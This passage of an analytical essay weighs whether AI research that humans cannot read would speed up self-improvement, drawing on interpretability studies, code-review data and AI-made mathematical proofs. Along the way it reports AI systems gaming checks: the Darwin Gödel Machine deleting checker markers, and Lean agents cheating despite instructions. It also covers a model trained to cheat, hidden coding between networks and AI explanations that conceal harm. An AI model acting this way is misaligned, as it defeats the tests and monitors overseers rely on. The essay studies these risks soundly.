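Thompson and Layzell also considered whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with feedback can work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a test lasting a few seconds would never reveal. But this one returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high, so a fault was very unlikely to build up. They could conclude this without knowing how the circuit measured time.

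This change took people far more effort to understand than to make. It was also an unusually hard case, because the mechanism depended on the physics of one chip, and tapping a signal sometimes stopped the circuit from working. By contrast, researchers can copy a neural network exactly and record every activation without disturbing it.

### An algorithm recovered from weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. The network had one layer of the type used in language models and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that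 researchers call grokking.

The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. In a smaller version of the problem, where each answer is the remainder after division by 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. The numbers 0 to 4 sit around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

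cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 3 and 4, this gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, which is largest when the two coincide. It repeats the calculation on other circles, where neighbouring numbers are further apart, and adds the scores:

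| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steps of 72 degrees | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with steps of 144 degrees | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, so a wrong answer that nearly ties with the right one on one circle scores lower on others.

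The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five circles cut its error by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation left out were mostly noise. The explanation is less complete for single neurons. A simple formula based on one circle fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well.

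Understanding the network also revealed progress that didn't show in its test scores. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well earlier versions of the network did with everything but the five circles removed. The rotation method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. But they could make this measurement only because they already knew which circles the finished network used, and it didn't let them predict when the jump would come.

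They reported that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", for a one-layer network trained on one task. Only some of that work carries over to similar networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same sum, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that an exact analysis of other kinds of remainder arithmetic would be difficult because not every operation has a known formula to look for. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), published three years after Nanda and colleagues' paper, still addresses the question of how training reliably arrives at the circles from random weights.

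### Tracing circuits in a language model

A language model performs many kinds of computation, and its neurons rarely have a single clear function. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, addresses this with a replacement model. Researchers train a substitute for some of the model's layers to give nearly the same output using features that are easier to interpret. They can then graph which features led to a particular answer.

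The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model. Goodfire, a company that replicated the method on a simple mechanism, explains one way to handle the difference. Suppose a layer puts out 10 and the substitute gives 9. The researchers add the missing 1 back as an error term, so the rest of the model receives the correct value. The final answer then matches the original model's, but nobody has explained the part that the error term supplied.

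In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. If 50 words took three hours and the work grew in proportion, 10,000 words of reasoning would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Even for short, simple prompts, Anthropic's method captured just a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it found might have been produced by the tools. The first version also left out how the model moves information between words, though a later extension covers some of this.

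These figures support the fourth premise, at least for 2025. A person needed hours to understand part of one answer that the model produces in seconds.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method that takes much less work. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a model's activations into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes at that point or later, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get one matrix. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would typically lead the model to write, even if it doesn't write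 them this time.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". None of these words appeared in the text Claude wrote.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues changed them. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered. When they replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. Across 14 categories, the substituted word became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

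The lens captures only a small part of the model's activity. About 25 of its word vectors are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. But this part has a large effect on the model's answers for its size. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read, about 6 or 7 per cent of each, and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the substituted concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

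When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable part altogether, Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions, but did very badly on questions that required it to combine facts in several steps. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts. So the lens is most useful for flexible reasoning and misses much of what a model does automatically. Training can make a behaviour automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might then miss a harmful one.

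The method is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of how the model is using them. In the first third of the layers the results are mostly noise, and even in later layers some word lists make no sense. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

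The lens may also work less well on latent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may keep their thoughts in a form close to words because they can only produce words. If so, a model trained to pass vectors to itself would be less likely to keep its thoughts in that form, and the lens might work worst on the models people most need it for.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

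Understanding a change to a model doesn't necessarily require understanding the whole model. Model diffing compares a model before and after a change. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is easy, but the result is only a list of numbers. For example, anyone with both versions of the small model that GPT-6 Astra edited could list exactly which weights had changed without knowing why the model had become better at mathematics. Running both versions on the same text and comparing their activations is more informative.

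Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. Both versions gave similar replies, so comparing the replies alone would have missed a difference that appeared while the models read the user's sentence. The later version had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" among its top words, whereas the earlier one had words such as "pain" and "now".

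They also compared four stages of a model other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. Before that training, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" hardly ever appeared in the lens on ordinary coding requests. They appeared after the model had merely read documents about cheating, became more common after it practised on coding tasks, and declined only partly after safety training. They didn't appear at any stage on requests unrelated to coding, so comparing the stages only on ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed the problem.

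Another experiment comes closer to measuring how much of a change the method can explain. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interrupting. On a test of whether the model would admit that an agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The lens showed more words about ethics and reflection than before training. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 of these words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. This shrank the gap between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so these vectors accounted for about 83 per cent of the improvement.

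The same approach explained much less of the improvement on a test of deceptive role-play. Training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so the gap between them shrank by only about 24 per cent, from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the change must have worked through other words or something the lens couldn't detect.

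In both tests, the researchers had designed the training themselves and knew what kind of words to look for. Someone examining a machine-made change that made a model better at mathematics would start without that knowledge, and the change might not correspond to any word.

Even a small difference can be hard to interpret. Thompson and Layzell found the evolved circuit's first ancestor that responded to pitch at all and compared it with its immediate predecessor, which didn't. The two had identical logic diagrams. The comparison helped rule out one explanation but didn't identify the right one, because the important difference lay in how the change interacted with the rest of the chip. Similarly, the effect of a few edited weights depends on the millions that stayed the same.

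### Can AI do the reverse-engineering?

The obvious reply to the fourth premise is that AI can do this work too. If AI becomes a thousand times faster at changing models, it may also become much faster at explaining them. Nanda and colleagues thought in 2023 that larger models would require automated analysis, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI might help people interpret circuit graphs.

Researchers have automated some of the reverse-engineering. A program can run the J-lens on every step of a transcript and flag suspicious words for a person to check. Others have automated part of the labelling of circuit graphs, but so far they have shown this only for short factual prompts on a small open model. They don't claim it works for long reasoning or for a model that is trying to mislead them.

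More ambitious methods have a language model describe an activation in full sentences. Some insert the activation into a prompt and ask the model to explain it. Others train a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third approach trains one network to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't. They also take much more computation, and Gurnee and colleagues warn of a greater risk of confabulation, meaning a plausible description that doesn't match the activation's contents.

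Reconstruction looks like a good safeguard against made-up descriptions, which shouldn't contain enough information to rebuild the activation. But two networks trained together might learn to use word choice as a code, so that the reconstruction succeeds even though the text misleads a human reader. Text can carry information that people don't see in it, as in the owl experiment, where a model passed on a preference through lists of numbers.

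A more basic problem with having a model such as Claude explain its own workings is that it can't describe most of its processing, just as people can't describe how they recognise a face. When Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the readable part of Claude's activations, Claude usually reported it if asked, but it seldom reported concepts planted elsewhere. Claude may also leave out things that the lens can detect. When the researchers made it begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude argued for the option without objecting.

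Even a reliable readout can lead to a wrong explanation. When Claude was told not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the model before assistant training. Gurnee and colleagues suggest only tentatively that Claude had noticed its failure to suppress the thought, because the instruction itself might have prompted the words. An AI that explained thousands of changes a day would have to avoid accepting many explanations that are plausible but unproven.

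Small error rates add up quickly in a long explanation. If an automatic system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step explanation has a 36 per cent chance of being entirely correct. If a separate check catches four-fifths of the wrong steps and the system fixes them, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Checking is far from perfect even when the work is readable. Anthropic's automatic code reviewer missed most of the bugs behind past incidents.

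If people use one unreadable model to explain a change made by another, they seem to need a third to check the second, and so on. Using an older, better-tested model as the explainer, as the company in *AI 2027* does for monitoring, doesn't end this regress, because nobody has fully reverse-engineered the older model either.

The regress stops if people can test the explanation without trusting whoever wrote it. Suppose an AI had proposed that the network for remainders uses five circles. A person could remove everything else from the network's output and check whether the answers were still right. Nanda and colleagues tested their own idea this way, and the test would be just as convincing if the idea had come from a machine. The test program can be ordinary, readable code, and running it takes much less effort than finding the five circles did.

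But such a test works best on a complete explanation. Nanda and colleagues could claim that nothing outside the five circles mattered, and a single experiment could have refuted them. Nobody can yet make such a claim about a change to a large language model. An explanation that covers 24 per cent of a change may be correct and still omit the harmful part, and an AI with something to hide could offer such an explanation. People would have to test both whether the explanation is true and how much of the change it accounts for, using situations that the AI hadn't chosen.

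The fourth premise therefore holds up better for finding an explanation than for checking one. The cases so far differ greatly in cost and completeness:

| Case | Effort | Coverage | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Two to three weeks of machine time to breed it, then a separate study by hand | Explains how the circuit produces a steady output, but not how it records the length of a pulse | Locked cells, measured signals, and tried a simulation and a rebuilt copy, both of which failed |
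| Remainder arithmetic, Nanda and colleagues | "Significant" manual work on a one-layer network | 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores; a good fit for 433 of 512 neurons | Removed everything outside the five circles, and the error fell |
| *Circuit Tracing*, 2025 | A few hours of human work per prompt of tens of words | A fraction of the computation, even on short prompts | Validation tools for the graphs, which describe an approximate substitute |
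| J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues | One matrix per layer, computed once, then one multiplication per readout | At most 10 per cent of the variation in activations | Swapped one word's vector for another, which put the new word among the five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials |
| Reflection training before and after, Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens readouts from both versions, filtered with a hand-picked word list | About 83 per cent of the improvement on one test and 24 per cent on another | Removed the new words' vectors from both versions and repeated the tests |

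## Whether unreadable work speeds the loop up or slows it down

If unreadable methods turn out to be more productive, a company that adopts them will make faster progress. The argument's last premise is the stronger claim that people will slow the research down or drop out, and that growth will feed on itself once they are gone. Whether that happens depends on how the advantage of unreadable work changes as AI improves, and on how much of the research had been waiting for people. The growth models of Cunningham and colleagues and of Burtsev don't include readability, so the calculations below extend the growth condition to cover it. These calculations are not from either paper, and their numbers are only illustrations.

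### A one-off boost or a stronger loop

Suppose that switching to unreadable methods makes research four times as productive, however capable the AI is. The yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A, is then

new improvements per year = gain × A^E

with a gain of 4. At any given level of A, progress is four times as fast as it would have been. But E, the total elasticity, stays the same, and it is E that has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

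If E is 0.6 and a doubling of A would have taken a year, it now takes three months. The next four doublings take about 4, 5, 7 and 9 months, and after that progress is back to its old pace. The company still benefits greatly, because it makes five doublings in a little over two years instead of more than nine.

The result changes if the gain grows with capability. If the gain is proportional to A^d, the yearly improvement is proportional to A^E × A^d, or A^(E + d). With E at 0.9 and d at 0.15, the exponent is 1.05, just over the threshold of 1. A d of 0.15 means that each doubling of efficiency increases the advantage of unreadable work over readable work by about 11 per cent. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes nearly 15 months if the gain stays constant and just under 11 months if it grows at this rate.

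If the loop is already close to the threshold, a small advantage that keeps growing can therefore push it past, which a large constant advantage can't do. If E is only 0.6, the advantage has to grow by more than 32 per cent with every doubling.

Nobody has measured d, and the indirect evidence is mixed. When researchers asked four models to edit their own weights, only the largest improved itself, so direct editing may become more useful as models grow. But models' abilities have grown more slowly when they don't write out their reasoning than when they do. If that comparison is a fair guide, unwritten reasoning has been losing value relative to written reasoning, so d is negative for that kind of work and relying on it would weaken the loop.

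### What a day of understanding costs

A research cycle might take ten days, with machines working for nine and a person then spending one day understanding the result before the next cycle starts. If the machines become ten times faster, their part shrinks to 0.9 days and the whole cycle to 1.9, so research is 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines couldn't make research more than ten times as fast, because the person would still need a day to understand each result.

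Now suppose the result is unreadable and she needs five days to reverse-engineer it. The cycle takes 5.9 days, and the gain drops to 1.7-fold. If the company instead replaces her with a test that takes a tenth of a day, the cycle takes one day and the gain is tenfold.

Waiting for people also lowers E, because faster machines shorten only their own part of the cycle. When machine work takes 0.9 days out of 1.9, making the machines 1 per cent faster makes research 0.47 per cent faster. In the earlier example, A contributes 0.3 to E directly and the route through AI contributes 0.9, for a total of 1.2. If the route through AI is 47 per cent as strong, E falls to 0.73. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each case.

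| After the machine work | Cycle with machines ten times faster | Gain | Limit of the gain | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day of understanding | 1.9 days | 5.3 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Five days of reverse-engineering | 5.9 days | 1.7 | 2 | 0.44 |
| A test of 0.1 days | 1.0 days | 10 | 100 | 1.11 |

On these numbers, the fifth premise looks right. The loop rises above the threshold once people no longer have to understand each result.

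But the company could use the same quick test on readable work and get the same tenfold gain. The speed comes from not waiting for people, whether or not they could have understood the result. Unreadability does increase the delay from keeping people involved. A company that insists on understanding the work takes 1.9 times as long per cycle as one that relies on the test if the work is readable, and 5.9 times as long if it isn't. The longer delay is much harder to justify to investors or to a rival's customers. If the company still insists on understanding, an unreadable method has to achieve about three times as much per cycle as a readable one to match its rate of progress.

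The test eventually becomes a bottleneck too. If the machines are a hundred times faster, their work takes 0.09 days and the test takes more than half the cycle, so E is back at 0.73.

The premise looks weaker if a shortage of chips also holds up the research. Suppose five of the nine machine days go on experiments that faster agents can't shorten. Agents that are ten times faster then reduce only the other four days, to 0.4. The cycle takes 6.4 days when a person spends a day understanding the work and 5.5 when the test replaces the person, so dropping the person speeds research up by only 16 per cent. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an explosion. They also point out that regulation or slow adoption may lead a company to keep employing researchers whom machines could replace.

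The example also exaggerates how long machines have to wait. People can study one change while the machines work on the next, as long as the company is willing to undo later work if a fault is found. People can also skip the failures. In the search for new architectures, only five designs reached the largest size tested, and a person trying to understand the results could start with those.

### Insisting on understanding

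A company that wants people to understand every change needs enough people to read them all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that had too few reviewers, using data on about 196,000 changes proposed by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of all changes to AI.

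Between early 2025 and early 2026, the number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The number of changes with no human reviewer therefore rose about ninefold.

People also commented less in the reviews they still did. The share of changes with a written comment from a person fell from 39 per cent at the start to 21 per cent at the end. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers probably had to spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable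 changes by the same developer.

All of this was ordinary code that nobody had to reverse-engineer, but within a year there was too much of it for human reviewers to keep up with. If each change had taken five times as long to understand, the same reviewers could have commented on about 4 per cent of the changes.

So far, reading less of the code doesn't seem to have done the company much harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these are crude measures, which miss outages, defects that take time to appear, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what staff could spend on it. Management tracked merged changes per engineer, which showed the speed-up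 but not the drop in reading. The researchers recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well, and deciding in advance which changes may go in without a human reader.

Burtsev expects human review to become a tighter bottleneck as output rises, which would reduce the share of potential gains that reaches the next model. Unreadable methods might, for example, raise the potential gain from 1.5 to 2 times the rate at which research gets harder. If reviewers fell behind and the share reaching the next model dropped from 70 to 50 per cent, the reproduction number would fall from 1.05 to 1, making the loop slightly weaker despite the better methods.

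### Accepting work on a test or a proof

Accepting work that nobody has followed is easiest to justify in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof. The programming language Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A person then only has to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they are supposed to.

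OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, also released in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI says, in an account Willison quotes on his blog, that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. They produced about 130 billion tokens in the process. Even if all of that were plain English, a person would need more than 3,000 years to read it full-time.

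Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. The estimate is rough and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook. But even if it is ten times too high, the machines did in less than a day what would have taken a person more than six years. That saves far more time than replacing a day spent understanding the work with a tenth of a day spent testing it.

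In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof.

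Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Errors could spread in AI research as the sign error did, because each version builds on the last and an undetected fault can affect everything that follows.

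Even a successful check in Lean verifies only the proof written in the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the code for the fluid proof with the written paper and found that the code often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change, so the check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study of this mismatch. He thinks the code contains a solution, but not quite the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who work through the paper to learn how the problem was solved are studying an argument that no computer has checked.

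A correct proof that nobody understands answers one question but doesn't help people with the next. A writer in The Conversation said that a mathematician colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of the colleague's favourite problems. Such a proof may not slow down a machine, which can cite the theorem and carry on.

OpenAI has been more cautious with a later result. In late October, it announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has not published the proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. OpenAI's insistence on understanding the proof is delaying its publication.

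Most AI research has no theorem to prove, and nobody can write down in advance everything a better language model should do. Cunningham and colleagues think that checking work on making finished models run faster or getting better answers out of them takes few resources, while checking new architectures takes many. A faster routine can realistically be tested in a tenth of a day, but a new architecture may need weeks of training at full size before anyone knows whether it's better. Taking people out of the process doesn't shorten that training.

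### How optimising against a test corrupts it

A test may be a good guide to quality until people or machines start working to pass it. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) gives an example from academic publishing. Good writing used to take months of effort, so reviewers treated a polished paper as a sign of careful research. Language models now produce polished text on demand, so polish is no longer a reliable sign of careful research, even if nobody has cheated. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

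Luck can have the same effect. Suppose a test always passes a real improvement, but also passes a useless change 2 per cent of the time. If a company tries 150 useless changes, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If machines propose 1,000 changes, ten of which are real improvements, the test passes all ten and about 20 of the useless ones, so two-thirds of what the company accepts does nothing. That share rises as good ideas become harder to find. With one real improvement in 1,000, about 95 per cent of the accepted changes are useless, even though the test is as accurate as before.

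A search guided by scores tries variations on whatever scored well, and a change can score well because it exploits a mistake in the scoring. This is how the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent came to delete the markers that its checker looked for. Agents also try to cheat in formal mathematics. The Next Web reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures in Lean, and that 14 per cent cheated although DeepMind had told them not to. A more capable agent will find more scoring mistakes to exploit. If a company then trains the next model on work that passed, that model may learn to exploit them from the start.

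Companies can hide the score that decides which change survives, as Weco did with AIDE², and replace tests that are no longer useful. But every choice made with a hidden score reveals a little about it, and writing new tests takes time. If people have to write them, that work again delays the research.

In the ten-day example, the test made research ten times as fast, but only if every change it accepted was a real improvement. If half of them do nothing, the gain is fivefold, slightly less than the 5.3 the company would get by having a person understand readable work. When the work is unreadable, having a person understand it gives a gain of only 1.7, so the test would still be faster if four-fifths of the accepted changes did nothing. A company that can't read its machines' work therefore has a reason to accept a much worse test than a company that can. This assumes that bad changes are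 merely useless. If some do damage that nobody notices for months, relying on the quick test could easily be slower.

### Letting AI systems check

If AI systems do the checking, the checking can speed up with everything else. Suppose an AI takes one day to examine a result. When the machines get ten times faster, so does the checking, and the ten-day cycle shrinks to one day. The gain then has no upper limit, and in the example E stays at its full 1.2. Kostakos expects academic publishing to end up with AI writing and reviewing the papers, because machines already produce text faster than people can read it. That prediction doesn't require the papers to be unreadable.

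The main weakness is that several AI reviewers may make the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared them with scientists reviewing papers from Nature and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of people. If three reviewers each miss 30 per cent of serious faults, and their misses are independent, all three miss a fault 2.7 per cent of the time. If they all miss the same faults, that rises to 30 per cent, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed. AI reviewers are somewhere in between. Part of their agreement may be a good sign, since two competent reviewers should both notice an obvious fault.

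The AI reviewers were also useful. Nearly 82 per cent of the points that only they raised were correct, and replacing one person on a panel with one AI hardly reduced the variety of criticism. But a panel made up entirely of AI reviewers made only 46 per cent of a human panel's specific criticisms, though it covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that the human panel criticised.

A large AI conference, AAAI-26, tried AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed the people involved. About 54 per cent found the AI reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), but 49 per cent said the reviews missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

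These reviewers were reading English, which language models handle best. An AI checker can't read edited weights the same way, so it has to rely on its own tests or on interpretability tools that explain only part of a change. AI checking could therefore keep up with any volume of readable work, but for unreadable work it would have the same problems as testing.

### The weights were never readable

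One objection is that deep learning has always advanced without anyone understanding the weights, so it's hard to see why unreadable weights would exclude people from the research now. The growth estimates also come from years when nobody could read the weights, so the estimates already include any slowdown this causes.

The reply is that people could read everything else, including why someone thought a change was worth trying. A machine that edits weights directly, or sends its results to other machines as vectors, makes some of that unreadable too.

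I think the objection still removes a good part of the argument.

In the ten-day cycle, the one day of understanding was spent on code, data and results, not weights, so unreadable weights don't lengthen it. It would grow to five days only if the code, data or experiment records also became unreadable, and nearly all of these have stayed readable in the AI research that companies and academics have described.

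### AI systems can't read the weights either

Another objection is that unreadability should hinder machines as well as people, because today's models can't interpret their own weights either. Even if a model detects that it loses track of long tasks, that finding doesn't identify which of its billions of weights to change.

This could cancel out the benefit of removing people from the loop. Suppose unreadable designs double the machines' search time. With machines ten times faster, their part of the cycle then takes 1.8 days instead of 0.9. The quick test brings the total to 1.9 days, the same as for readable work that people spend a full day understanding.

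Unreadable work may slow machines less than it slows people, though. Two models can exchange vectors through a trained converter even if neither can explain what the vectors mean, and an agent can run hundreds of trials in the time a person needs to think about one. Even if unreadable work slows both, people lose their role in the loop if it slows them much more. But machines also do better with explanations. The architecture search could apply its lessons to other families of models only because it had written them down as rules.

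Some people in AI safety worry about the opposite development, in which better interpretability tools let AI systems read and edit their own weights. Adjusting millions of small circuits one by one is repetitive work, which suits machines better than looking for a conceptual breakthrough. Self-editing of this kind would be much closer to the self-improvement Yudkowsky described in 2008, and the loop would speed up because the weights had become readable. Sceptics answer that progress has come from more compute and more experiments, and that understanding models in order to edit them has contributed little so far. If it started contributing more, the same tools would let people read the changes too, although they would still have to keep up with how many there were.
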